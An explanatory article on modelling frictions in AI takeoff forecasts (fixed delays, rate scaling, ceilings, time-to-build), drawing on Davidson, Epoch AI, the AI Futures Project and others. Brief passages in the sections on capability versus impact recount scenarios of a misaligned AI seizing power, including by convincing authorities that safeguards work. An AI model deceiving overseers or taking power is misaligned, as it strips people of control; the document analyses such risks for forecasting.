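# Fixed delays and slower growth rates as ways to represent frictions in AI takeoff forecasts

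## Three ways to add a friction to a takeoff forecast

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from doing some of people's mental work to doing all of it, or doing it far better than people can. To forecast when takeoff will start and how long it will last, several groups have built quantitative takeoff models. These are sets of equations that start from today's chips, spending and research staff and project what AI systems will be able to do each year.

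Those equations leave out much of what slows progress in practice. Companies need time to build data centres and to rearrange work around a new tool, a large training run takes months, and regulators may forbid some uses. A friction is anything like this that makes real progress or adoption slower or smaller than a model without it predicts. A forecaster can correct for a friction by moving the whole forecast later, slowing its growth, or limiting how high it can go. Two such corrections can give the same start date for takeoff but durations that differ by years.

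### What the models compute

An influential example is the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson described in a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Davidson measured takeoff duration from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. The calculation essentially divides a distance by a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute (training computation, adjusted for algorithmic efficiency) needed to get from the first milestone to the second. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, though he considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. The speed is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run, which is the sum of the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency, computation per dollar, and spending. With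 human investment as the only driver, a simple version gives about half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts about eight years.

The full model then lets AI do part of the research that improves AI, creating a feedback loop that speeds up progress. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, takeoff now lasts about five years. Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs. Among those that reached full automation by 2100, the median takeoff lasted just under three years, while a tenth lasted less than 0.8 years and a tenth more than 12.5.

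Later models change the components but keep much of the structure. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), investment buys effective compute, effective compute automates a share of labour tasks, automation raises economic output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. The model projects gross world product, the size of the largest training run and the share of tasks that AI performs over time. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates dates for a series of milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding systems, and the last is superintelligence. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) examines the narrower question of whether better software alone can keep progress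 accelerating while the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed, and finds that it can in 49% of the simulations.

All of these modellers name frictions that they left out, and their reasons differ. Epoch AI says *GATE* omits limits on data, electricity and chip-making capacity, the time workers need to retrain, and regulations that could reserve occupations such as judge or lawyer for humans. It says that including every such bottleneck would be impractical, and that there is little evidence for setting even the parameters *GATE* already has. Tadepalli's model counts only the computation used to run automated researchers, so it cannot show whether a shortage of computation for training or experiments would stop the acceleration.

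Davidson's milestones exclude most frictions, because "readily" means that firms could profitably switch to AI within a year if they made it a priority, whether or not they do. The Full Takeoff Model therefore describes a capability takeoff, the rise in what AI systems can do, and leaves aside the impact takeoff, the rise in AI's effects on the economy or the world.

The AI Futures Project now deliberately leaves frictions out of its forecasts. According to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its forecasters had been unclear about whether to include them, and some had assumed the opposite of what their documentation implied. They now forecast dates on the assumption that things go "as fast as is technically feasible". Anyone using one of these dates to predict what will actually happen has to add frictions.

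### The three forms

Let C(t) be the baseline trajectory, the path of capability or impact that a model predicts without the added friction. If C(t) crosses an earlier milestone at date T1 and a later one at date T2, the takeoff duration is T2 − T1.

A fixed delay, or lag, of length L replaces C(t) with C(t − L). Both arrival dates move later by L, so the time between them and the steepness of the curve at any given level stay the same.

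Rate scaling replaces C(t) with C(t0 + s(t − t0)), where s is a number below one and t0 is the date from which the friction acts. After t0, each calendar year brings s years' worth of baseline progress. A milestone due at T in the baseline arrives at t0 + (T − t0)/s, so the friction delays later milestones more than earlier ones, and the time between milestones due at T1 and T2 grows to (T2 − T1)/s. The forecaster has to specify t0 because "sixty percent of the speed" doesn't determine when a milestone arrives without a date for when the slowdown begins.

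A ceiling limits the level instead of the timing. A hard cap gives min(C(t), K), so the path follows the baseline up to K and then stays flat. A fixed share of potential gives k·C(t), with k below one, so actual use is always, say, 80% of what AI could do.

| Form | Path with the friction | Arrival date | Takeoff duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | C(t − L) | Later by L for every milestone | Unchanged |
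| Rate scaling | C(t0 + s(t − t0)) | Later, and more so for distant milestones | Longer by the factor 1/s, if t0 precedes the first milestone |
| Hard cap | min(C(t), K) | Unchanged up to K, never above it | Unchanged up to K; no end if the second milestone lies above K |
| Fixed share | k·C(t) | When the baseline reaches 1/k times the milestone, if it ever does | Depends on the shape of the curve |

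Suppose that a model run from the start of 2027 puts the first milestone at the start of 2030 and the second at the start of 2033. A two-year delay moves them to 2032 and 2035, and takeoff still lasts three years. If progress instead runs at 0.6 of the predicted speed from the start of 2027, three years of baseline progress take five calendar years and six take ten, so the milestones arrive in 2032 and 2037, and takeoff lasts five years. Someone who learns only that the first milestone has slipped to 2032 cannot tell whether progress was delayed or slowed. The same ambiguity arises for every delay L and relative speed s that satisfy L = (T1 − t0)(1/s − 1).

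The starting date matters too. If the slowdown to 0.6 begins at the start of 2029, the milestones fall about eight months into 2030 and 2035. Takeoff still lasts five years, but the first milestone is much less late. If the slowdown begins at the start of 2031, the first milestone arrives on time and the second slips to the spring of 2034. A friction that begins in the middle of takeoff therefore lengthens it without changing the date of the first milestone, so that date can't be used to predict the delay.

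For the ceiling, let the milestones be 20% and 100% of tasks, with a straight line between them. A hard cap at 80% leaves the 20% milestone in 2030. Use then follows the baseline until it reaches 80% in the spring of 2032, and stays there. If use is instead a fixed 80% of the tasks AI is capable of, it also never reaches 100%, but it reaches 20% about two months later than the baseline, when AI is capable of 25% of tasks, and reaches 80% only in 2033. Users of *GATE* can set hard caps on hardware efficiency, software efficiency, or the largest training run, the last to imitate regulation. Those caps act on inputs to the feedback loop, so they don't simply flatten output at a fixed level as min(C(t), K) would.

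Applying the delay formula C(t − L) from today would put today's AI back where it was L years ago. The formula suits a quantity that already trails another, as use trails capability. For a halt that begins at t0, the path instead stays at C(t0) for L years and then resumes as C(t − L). Every milestone after the halt still arrives L years later.

In practice, forecasters correct their models by hand, and the corrections rarely match one of the three methods exactly, though some come close. The AI Futures Project uses rate scaling when it adjusts the timetable of *AI 2027* by a pace multiplier, which is the observed speed of progress divided by the predicted speed. Davidson expected takeoff to last about 30% longer than the simulations showed, which is equivalent to takeoff running at 0.77 times the simulated speed, but made no claim about the years before takeoff.

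Other corrections fit none of the three forms. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave each simulated takeoff a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum length, to allow for unknown steps in AI research that have to happen in sequence. Such a minimum stretches a four-week takeoff to six months but leaves a four-year one unchanged. Eli Lifland's adjustments in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* pull in opposite directions. Lifland moved the median date of the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown errors in the model and possible data shortages, but raised the chance that superintelligence follows within three years from 43% to 60%, largely because the model omits the automation of chip design and production. Neither a fixed delay nor a single speed below one can produce both a later start and a shorter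 takeoff. Lifland was correcting for missing accelerators as well as missing frictions, and the two affect different parts of the curve.

### When a lower level amounts to a later date

Often the doubt concerns the level. A forecaster may suspect that a benchmark exaggerates what AI can do in real work by some factor F. If progress is exponential, this is a fixed delay under another name. Let d be the doubling time, so that C(t) = C(0)·2^(t/d). Dividing by F gives

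C(t)/F = C(0)·2^((t − d·log2 F)/d) = C(t − d·log2 F),

which is the baseline moved later by L = d × log2 F. A factor of 8 is three doublings. At a doubling time of four months, it costs twelve months.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, relied on this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The paper measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with 50% probability, where length is the time a skilled human needs. The horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years. METR noted that, at that rate, a tenfold error in the absolute measurements would change arrival dates by only about two years (by the formula, 7 × 3.32 is 23 months). Tadepalli, drawing on METR's 2026 data, gives a doubling time of four to seven months. At four months, the same error would change arrival dates by about 13 months, so discounting the measured horizon delays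 the forecast less when the trend is faster.

On the same curve, rate scaling lowers the forecast by a factor that keeps growing. With a four-month doubling time and a speed of 0.6, the real level is 2.3 times below the baseline after one year and 12 times below it after three. A single measured gap between forecast and reality is compatible with either a constant factor or a growing one, but a second measurement some time later can distinguish them. The formula also shows that a fixed share is a true ceiling, putting some milestones out of reach, only when the potential has a maximum, as the share of tasks does. If use is always an eighth of a potential that grows exponentially without limit, it still reaches every milestone, but later.

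On a curve that rises faster than an exponential, the same discount delays later milestones by less. In general, a discount of F delays a milestone by the time the baseline needs for its next log2 F doublings, and on such a curve each doubling is shorter than the last. For example, C(t) = A/(T* − t) grows without bound as t approaches the date T*. Dividing it by 8 delays each milestone by seven eighths of the time between its baseline date and T*. A first milestone due 24 months before T* comes 21 months late, and a second due 4 months before T* comes three and a half months late. Takeoff, the time between the two, shrinks from 20 months to two and a half.

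So a friction of this kind makes takeoff start later but take less time, whereas rate scaling makes it take longer. No real quantity becomes infinite, and the result assumes that the discount applies only to what people get out of AI, while the feedback loop still runs at full speed. A delay inside the loop would change the curve itself.

Forecasters disagree about whether AI progress follows such a curve. The AI Futures Project argues that AI systems will eventually outperform humans on tasks of any length, so the time horizon must at some point rise towards infinity. It also finds that the fastest takeoffs in its model usually need a loop in which every doubling takes less time than the one before. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects to how heavily the forecast depends on the assumed shape of this curve. It notes that the one parameter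 governing the shape could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and suggests that the time horizon may be too poorly defined to pin the parameter down. That is a difference of 21 years, whereas a tenfold error in the curve's level would move the date by about two years. The AI Futures Project has partly conceded the point. Its 2026 update gives most weight to another measure, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, in part because the forecast depends less on how sharply that trend bends.

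### Time before takeoff and time during it

In the example above, the baseline leaves three years before the first milestone and three between the milestones. The two-year delay changes these to five and three, while the speed of 0.6 changes them to five and five. Both give governments and companies two more years to prepare before the first milestone. Only the slower rate also gives them two more years between the milestones to observe the intermediate systems, find out what goes wrong and change course before more capable ones arrive. A delay works about as well for preparation that can start without the systems, such as drafting laws or training inspectors, but anything that depends on experience with them has to happen during takeoff.

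In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra bases the case for slowing AI on slowing the rate of change during takeoff. Cotra measures takeoff by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, each calendar year brings once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. On the fast view, software improves itself within months to a level far beyond people, and centuries' worth of technology follows in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop also requires automating the physical production of what AI runs on, and the change takes years. Cotra argues that slowing down is worthwhile if it gives people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before they face that of 2200.

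The same measure matters for rivalry between countries, because a six-month lead in AI could be decisive if it brings a lead of centuries in weapons. A fixed delay that affects every country equally does not change that advantage. If progress instead runs at 0.6 times the baseline speed, a lead of six calendar months is worth only 3.6 months of baseline progress.

Cotra adds in a note that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably also expect a later first milestone. Unlike a fixed delay, rate scaling links the two whenever it starts before the first milestone, because the same value of s makes takeoff both later and slower.

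In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson finds two connections, with opposite signs, between when full automation arrives and how long takeoff lasts. The first comes from the difficulty of building AI that can do every cognitive task. If such AI is easier to build, it arrives sooner, and the gap between it and the 20% milestone can be shorter. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement from about 10^36 to about 10^31 operations, the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2034, and the median takeoff shrank from 2.9 years to 1.7.

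If the difficulty is held fixed, the relationship reverses. A longer takeoff then means that the 20% milestone is lower on the scale, so AI starts to speed up research earlier and full automation comes sooner. In Davidson's trials, shortening takeoff by two years delayed full automation by three. Cotra's link therefore holds among people who disagree about how hard the problem is, and for frictions that slow the whole process. It fails when a forecaster lengthens takeoff by placing the 20% milestone lower, because that brings full automation forward, which no friction does.

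Scott Alexander, who tried the public version of the Full Takeoff Model for the blog Astral Codex Ten, found that most changes to its inputs moved the dates a little "without altering the shape of the curve". The two inputs that could remove the explosive part altogether were how much extra researchers working in parallel still help and how much the tasks that AI cannot do hold up the rest. Both act inside the feedback loop. This was an impression from moving sliders, and it applies only to whether the curve bends upward. How long the takeoff lasts is less robust, since in Davidson's own analysis the training requirement, which also moves the dates, affects takeoff speed more than any other input.

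## Delays between capability and use in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson left adoption delays out of the Full Takeoff Model but discussed at some length how they would change its results. Davidson chose the model's inputs when the largest training run had used about 3 × 10^24 operations, and newer models, such as Epoch AI's *GATE* and the AI Futures Project's, have since replaced it for forecasting. Davidson's discussion of delays remains more relevant than the model's forecasts because the newer models leave out most of the same frictions.

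### How the model runs

According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model's core is three production functions, for goods and services, research on chips, and research on algorithms. Each turns capital, human labour and effective compute into output. At every time step, the program calculates the effective compute in the largest training run, finds the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform at that level, and assigns AI to those tasks. It then calculates how much research people and AI do together, improves the chips and algorithms accordingly, and updates world output and spending.

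Davidson's Full Takeoff Model has no delay between developing an AI system and using it, so AI starts work on a task as soon as it is capable enough and there are enough chips to run it. The model does include a delay between research on chips and the production of better ones, since chip factories need upgrading.

Davidson corrected for this by hand. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives the resulting probabilities for the time from the 20% milestone to the 100% milestone, if full automation becomes possible by 2100: about 10% for less than three months, 25% for less than a year, 50% for less than three years and 80% for less than ten. Davidson called these probabilities "not robust". With the lower training requirement of 10^31 operations, Davidson would have put 40% on less than a year and 70% on less than three.

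The summary for Open Philanthropy sets Davidson's estimates beside the raw simulations:

| Percentile | Simulated takeoff (years) | Davidson's estimate (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

The medians almost agree, but only because two corrections offset each other. Davidson lengthened takeoff by 30% to account for frictions, but also added about ten percentage points to the chance that it takes less than a year, mostly to account for a sudden jump in capability. The friction correction is visible at the 80th percentile, where it lengthens takeoff from 7.6 to 9.9 years. It covers slow use of AI in AI research, slow reallocation of workers and laborious tasks such as gathering data, but not an unusually large effort to slow down for safety, such as delaying deployment by more than six months.

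The medians are also less precise than they appear. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median takeoff of 3.6 years, while another published set of results from the same model gives 2.9 years. This difference is larger than the gap between Davidson's median and the simulated one.

### The year inside "readily"

Davidson's milestones already allow for some adoption work, since "readily" means that a firm that made the switch a priority would need at most a year for engineering and workflow changes. Most firms have other priorities, so the actual delay can be much longer.

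The one-year limit on adapting to AI applies at both milestones, so it does not directly lengthen the time between them. But it raises the level of capability needed to reach the first. Automating a fifth of a job is awkward when one person does all of it and each task depends on the others. Firms normally reorganise around a tool that does only part of a job, but this typically takes decades. With only a year to adapt, they need AI that fits into existing work with little change, and such AI may be only slightly easier to build than AI that can do the whole job.

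This moves the 20% milestone closer to the 100% milestone. At half an order of magnitude a year, the speed in Davidson's simplest estimate, each order of magnitude removed from the gap shortens takeoff by two years. So including an adoption friction in a milestone's definition shortens the measured takeoff, even though the friction slows actual adoption.

### From capability takeoff to impact takeoff

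The long version of the study, *Takeoff speeds report*, measures impact takeoff in the economy by how long annual growth in world output takes to rise from 5% to 20%. Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important than capability takeoff, but trusts the capability forecasts more because a forecast of impact needs all the same assumptions, plus others about regulation, physical equipment and the work of fitting AI into firms.

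A simple rule connects the two. Suppose AI becomes capable of an earlier milestone at date T1 and a later one at T2, and actual use follows after delays D1 and D2. Use then reaches the milestones at T1 + D1 and T2 + D2, so

impact duration = (T2 − T1) + (D2 − D1).

Only the difference between the delays matters. With capability milestones at the start of 2030 and the start of 2033, three pairs of delays give very different results:

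| Delays | D1 (years) | D2 (years) | Use reaches the milestones in | Impact duration (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 | 4 | 2034 and 2037 | 3 |
| Shrinking | 4 | 2 | 2034 and 2035 | 1 |
| Growing | 2 | 9 | 2032 and 2042 | 10 |

Of Davidson's examples, AI research comes closest to having equal delays. Regulation affects it less, and AI companies have good reason to use their best systems internally. Both delays are therefore small, and Davidson expects impact takeoff within AI research to follow capability takeoff fairly closely.

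Delays shrink if more advanced AI is easier to adopt. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation blocks almost all of AI's economic effect until a misaligned system takes power by force, and then the effect comes all at once. In more peaceful cases, a superhuman system might persuade regulators, honestly and with good arguments, to let it cure diseases, or companies might keep their best systems for their own research and release them only when that stops speeding up progress.

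The growing delays in the table match Davidson's main expectation for AI that stays under human control. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* estimates that capability takeoff will take about three years, but that actual use will take about ten years to go from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks. By the rule, the delay from capability to use must grow by at least seven years between the milestones.

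Davidson gives three reasons for the slower impact. New technologies typically take decades to affect economic growth, workers and organisations facing replacement will try to block AI, and people will hesitate to hand over nearly all decisions even with strong evidence that the AI is safe. The first reason doesn't explain why the delay should grow, because slow adoption also delays the early uses, and the two delays cancel out if they are equally long. Caution about handing over decisions explains it better, since it applies most to the last and most consequential tasks, such as running a government. Davidson held this view only weakly.

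A steadily growing delay is equivalent to rate scaling. If the delay grows by g years for every year of capability progress, use advances at 1/(1 + g) times the speed of capability. In the last row of the table, g is 7/3 and the relative speed is 0.3. A forecaster who says only that adoption "lags" capability leaves open whether the delay is fixed or growing, and therefore whether takeoff will last longer.

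When both milestones measure use, shrinking delays cannot make the duration of the impact takeoff negative, because use cannot reach 100% of tasks before it reaches 20%. The duration can be negative if one milestone measures use and the other measures capability. Davidson considers the time from AI that adds $10 trillion a year to world output to AI that could kill everyone if it wanted to. Only the first milestone has to wait for adoption, so D2, the delay for the second, is zero. If the dangerous capability arrives three years after the economic one and adoption takes four years, the dangerous capability comes a year before the economic effect. Davidson expected this interval to be many years shorter than the model predicts, and plausibly negative.

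### Different effects have different delays

AI's effects on growth, politics and war can lag capability by different amounts, so a single capability path can produce several impact takeoffs. Kokotajlo made this argument in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), where he criticized the habit of defining takeoff by economic growth. Paul Christiano, for example, had called a takeoff slow if world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year.

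Kokotajlo cares instead about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but perhaps through different abilities and after different lags. Anyone who uses growth to predict when the point of no return will come has to show that both the abilities and the lags are similar.

Kokotajlo gives reasons to think the delay between capability and use could be shorter for taking power than for speeding up economic growth. To speed up growth, firms may have to design and test new products, build factories and compete with established companies. By contrast, Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico, and a misaligned system might only have to convince the authorities that existing safeguards work. Suppose AI able to speed up growth arrives in 2030 and takes five years to do so, while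 AI able to take power arrives in 2033 and takes one year. The takeover then comes in 2034, a year before growth accelerates, even though the capability for it arrived later.

Two scenarios in the essay show how economic growth can be a misleading measure of takeoff speed. In one, adoption takes several years, and profitable applications of weaker systems give people plenty of warning. By the time those applications are widespread enough to raise growth, research has produced something far more powerful, and annual growth jumps from 3% to 300% without a period around 30%. In the other, a government pools its computing centres and suddenly creates human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system soon neutralises its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. By Christiano's measure, the first takeoff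 is fast and the second is slow. Kokotajlo classifies them the opposite way because people have more warning in the first.

As a precedent, Kokotajlo notes that European powers controlled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, whereas growth in world output picked up strongly only around 1850, though he advises against relying heavily on this analogy. In a later comment, he also reports Christiano's objection that AI products have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so firms could deploy a system and raise growth in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. The disagreement is about how long the first delay is compared with the time between generations of AI, which has to be judged from evidence on adoption.

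Davidson accepted that economic measures lag behind capability, but *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives only about a 15% chance that AI could disempower humanity before it adds $3 trillion a year to the economy outside AI research. Adding that much corresponds to automating about 6% of cognitive tasks, while Davidson expected AI to need the ability to do more than 60%, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower people. For disempowerment to become possible first, the delay between capability and use would have to be longer than the time AI takes to progress between those two levels.

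### A delay inside the feedback loop

The rule for impact duration takes the capability dates as given, but those dates change if the delay affects the use of AI in the research that improves AI.

In his work for Open Philanthropy, Davidson found that AI automation generally makes takeoff about 2.5 times shorter. The model's best-guess takeoff lasts five years, but without AI automation it would last about 12. That is longer than the simple estimate of eight years because the model includes more bottlenecks.

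A toy model in Davidson's notes gives the same factor. In it, x is the share of the distance to full automation that remains, so x is 0.8 at the 20% milestone. Without help from AI, progress has a constant speed of 1, so covering a remaining distance f takes time f. With help from AI, the speed is 1/x, as if researchers could concentrate on the share x of tasks that AI cannot yet do. The time is then the integral of x from 0 to f, which is f²/2. AI's help therefore shortens the time by a factor of 2/f, which is 2.5 when f = 0.8.

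The toy model can also show the effect of a delay inside the loop, where research always uses year-old AI. The speed at any moment is then 1/x, with x taken from one year earlier. If the model starts at x = 1 and is scaled so that takeoff would last 12 years without AI's help, takeoff lasts 4.8 years when research uses new AI at once. With the one-year delay, a numerical solution puts the 20% milestone two months later and full automation 20 months later, so takeoff lasts 6.3 years. The delay slows progress more towards the end because AI is improving faster by then, which leaves year-old systems further behind the best ones.

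A one-year delay that affects only the use of AI in the economy outside research would push both milestones for use back by 12 months, so the gap between them would remain 4.8 years. A delay of the same length that affects research would lengthen the takeoff.

Davidson did not expect large delays in AI research or chip production, because they don't deal directly with consumers and so face fewer regulations and less public distrust. Slow adoption in other industries can still affect the feedback loop, because automation raises output, which raises spending on chips. This effect matters later in takeoff. In the version of the model without bottlenecks, *Takeoff speeds report* finds that automation overtakes rising human investment as a source of progress in chips and algorithms once AI has automated about 25% of cognitive tasks. For spending on chips, the figure is about 45%.

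Adoption can also affect capability through funding, depending on what persuades investors. In the model, investment accelerates once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Davidson leaves open whether the money would come from investors impressed by demonstrations or from the revenue of AI companies. Slow adoption by ordinary businesses would delay funding, and therefore capability, if AI companies need revenue, but not if demonstrations are enough.

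### Davidson's limitations and the main criticism

The Open Philanthropy summary lists deployment delays among the model's limitations and says they could make takeoff slower or faster. If early systems come into use late, they do less to speed up research, so full automation comes later and takeoff is slower. Takeoff is faster if weaker AI has longer delays than stronger AI. Davidson concluded that the net effect depends on how takeoff is defined. If it is measured between two capability milestones, Davidson expected it to be slower than the model predicts. If both the start and end are defined by AI's actual impact, the shrinking delays might more than offset this slowdown.

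The model assumes that people move immediately from tasks AI has taken over to those it has not. If this reallocation takes time, fewer people work on improving AI and full automation comes later. The delay matters most when AI takes over entire jobs, because a worker who loses only some tasks can carry on with the rest. Davidson expected the effect to be larger in the wider economy than in AI research, since AI might take over all of trucking but was unlikely to replace a whole research job all at once.

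The most detailed published criticism is a review by Trent Kannegieter, posted on LessWrong with Davidson's encouragement. Kannegieter gives five independent arguments for later dates, which involve different kinds of friction. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would halt progress for about 20 months, until another chipmaker caught up with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Disputes over training data could delay progress by years, or could put a ceiling on automation by closing some sectors to it. The weakness of 2023's language models at abstract reasoning might stop progress for an unknown time, until someone found a new method.

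Kannegieter also questions the strength of the feedback loop. Automation may raise output by less than Davidson assumed, which would leave less money for research and chips. Adding researchers may also speed up progress by less than the model's default setting implies, because they get in each other's way or duplicate work. Kannegieter estimates that a larger penalty for these effects would move the most likely date of full automation from 2040 to 2045.

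All five arguments imply later dates, but they affect the length of takeoff differently. A 20-month halt lengthens takeoff by 20 months if it happens during takeoff, but not if it happens before the 20% milestone. The penalty for extra researchers would probably both delay and lengthen takeoff, since Davidson found it to be the third most important input for takeoff speed.

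## Investment delays in a model of explosive growth

In Davidson's toy model, a one-year delay lengthened takeoff because it affected the research that improves AI. The same thing happens when the feedback loop runs through investment. Output is invested in machines, the machines produce more output, and a delay in building them slows the cycle. Economists have studied this friction since the 1930s, calling it "time to build", and in the simplest models its effect on growth has an exact formula.

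### A delay between saving and new capital

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, ask whether AI that can replace human workers would cause explosive growth, which they define as the world economy growing by at least 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. In one of their models, technology stays constant and output depends only on labour and capital. Human labour limits growth because investment cannot produce more people. Once AI can do the same work, investment can increase labour as well as capital, and doubling both doubles output.

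The economy then grows at a constant rate, which depends on the share of its output it saves and the cost of an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that cost at $15,000, based on the price of chips and a best guess at how much computation a human brain performs. At this price, 30% growth requires saving about 20% of output, in line with past saving rates in Western countries.

This calculation assumes that saving turns into machines and AI workers at once. Appendix E of the paper drops the assumption and uses three equations, in which K stands for all capital, including AI workers:

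dK/dt = I

dI/dt = η(sY − I)

Y = AK

Here Y is output, A is the output that a unit of capital produces each year, and s is the share of output saved (not the relative speed in the formula for rate scaling). I is realised investment, the rate at which new capital comes into service. Without a delay, I equals sY and capital grows at the rate As. With a delay, I moves gradually towards sY at a speed that depends on η, so it is an average of past saving in which recent saving counts most. The mean delay is 1/η, and I closes half of any gap with sY in 0.69/η.

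To find the long-run growth rate, suppose that capital grows at a constant rate λ. Then I = λK and dI/dt = λ²K. Putting these into the second equation and dividing by K gives the characteristic polynomial of the system,

λ² + ηλ − Asη = 0,

whose positive root is

λ = (η/2) × (−1 + √(1 + 4As/η)).

The other root is negative and describes an initial adjustment that dies away. When η grows without limit, the delay shrinks to zero and λ approaches As. If η = As, λ is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, times As, the growth rate without a delay.

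So after the initial adjustment, the delay scales down the growth rate. Suppose As is 0.3 per year, continuously compounded, and the mean delay is 3.3 years. The delay then lengthens output's doubling time from 2.3 to 3.7 years, and the time it takes to rise tenfold from 7.7 to 12.4 years. A constant delay outside the loop would leave these times at 2.3 and 7.7 years.

The difference arises because the economy keeps growing while the machines are being built. Machines that enter service today were funded by the savings of an earlier, smaller economy, so they add less to the capital stock than today's savings would. This shortfall occurs at every moment while the economy is growing.

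### Whether the effect is small enough to ignore

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the effect "can be safely ignored" because A and s are far more uncertain, though perhaps with slightly more cautious values for the other inputs. Elsewhere in the paper, they call it a minor reduction in growth.

This is a reasonable judgement for the question of whether AI could cause explosive growth at all. In the model, growth is inversely proportional to the cost of an AI worker raised to the power 0.7, so multiplying growth by 0.618 has the same effect as doubling that cost from $15,000 to $30,000. The cost estimate depends on a guess about the brain and could easily be wrong by more than a factor of two.

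A 60% increase in the length of takeoff is large, though, at twice the 30% that Davidson added to account for frictions. The delay can also keep a borderline economy from reaching 30% growth. At a cost of $15,000 and a saving rate of 20%, the economy only just reaches 30% without a delay. A mean delay of three years reduces growth to 19%, and returning to 30% would require saving 38% of output.

The paper also appears to have inverted one of the numbers behind this judgement. Its appendix sets A at 2/3 per year and concludes that delays have a substantial effect only if 1/η is much longer than 18 months. But its earlier calculation, in which saving 20% of output gives growth of 0.3, implies an A of about 1.5 per year. With that value, 1/η would only need to be much longer than eight months, and Erdil and Besiroglu consider delays of a few years most likely.

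How much growth slows depends only on the product of the mean delay and the growth rate without a delay. The table shows the growth rate as a share of the undelayed rate for the smoothed delay in the appendix and for a sharp delay, where every machine takes exactly the same time to build.

| Undelayed growth rate × mean delay | Smoothed delay | Sharp delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
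| 1 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

A delay that has little effect at today's growth rates can therefore slow growth substantially during takeoff. With a smoothed delay of two years, an economy that would otherwise grow at 3% a year loses about a twentieth of its growth rate. One that would otherwise grow at 30% loses three tenths, and one that would otherwise grow at 100% loses half. A forecaster who fits a model to past growth and then speeds up the loop will miss most of this friction, because it has had little effect on past growth. Missing it barely changes the forecast dates of early milestones but makes the interval between early and late milestones too short.

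### Sharp delays and time to build

If every machine takes exactly τ years to build, capital follows

K′(t) = gK(t − τ),

where g is the growth rate without a delay, As in the earlier notation. Trying a constant growth rate λ gives λe^(λτ) = g. With g = 1 per year and τ = 1 year, λ is 0.567, so the doubling time rises from about 8 months to 15.

This is a standard equation in the economics of time to build. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (Fabbri, Faggian and colleagues, 2025) derives it for an economy whose output is proportional to the capital it had d years earlier. The equation's positive root is both the fastest growth rate the economy can sustain and the economy's real interest rate.

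Bambi, Di Girolami and colleagues (2016), in *Generically Distributed Investments on Flexible Projects and Endogenous Growth*, give a more general version that covers both kinds of delay. The growth rate λ equals the undelayed rate times the average of e^(−λu), where u is the time between paying for capital and using it. They prove that this equation has exactly one real root, which always lies between zero and the undelayed rate. Spending late in a project slows growth less than spending early, because less money is tied up in unfinished machines.

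The timing of spending within a project can make a large difference over time. In one calculation, projects take two years, and one economy spends most of the money near the end of each project while another spends it all at the start. After a century, the first economy is 37% richer. With five-year projects, it is 110% richer.

The general equation also explains why the sharp delay has the lower figure in every row of the table. The function e^(−λu) is convex, so for a given mean delay its average is lowest when all the delays are equal. When delays vary, machines that arrive early add more to growth than equally many late ones take away.

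The literature supports the mechanism better than it supports any particular number for a takeoff. Fabbri and colleagues credit Michał Kalecki's 1935 work as the first study of how construction time affects fluctuations in the whole economy. In 1982, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that time to build can amplify changes in technology and make them a major cause of business cycles. Neither study concerned explosive growth. Fabbri and colleagues also cite a dataset by Petya Koeva in which firms took about two years on average to install a plant, in both booms and recessions. A two-year delay would reduce 30% growth to about 21% if the delay were smoothed and 20% if it were sharp.

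Two results suggest that the simple formula is incomplete. Erdil and Besiroglu keep the saving rate fixed, whereas in the model of Bambi and colleagues a planner chooses it, and the delay lowers the return on saving. If that return falls below the rate at which people discount the future, an economy that would grow without the delay may not grow at all.

A sharp delay also makes an economy oscillate as it approaches its steady growth path, as Bambi (2008) proves in *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*. A burst of investment produces a burst of new capacity one delay later, which can fund another burst of investment. A temporary acceleration during such a cycle is weak evidence about the long-run growth rate.

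### When growth accelerates

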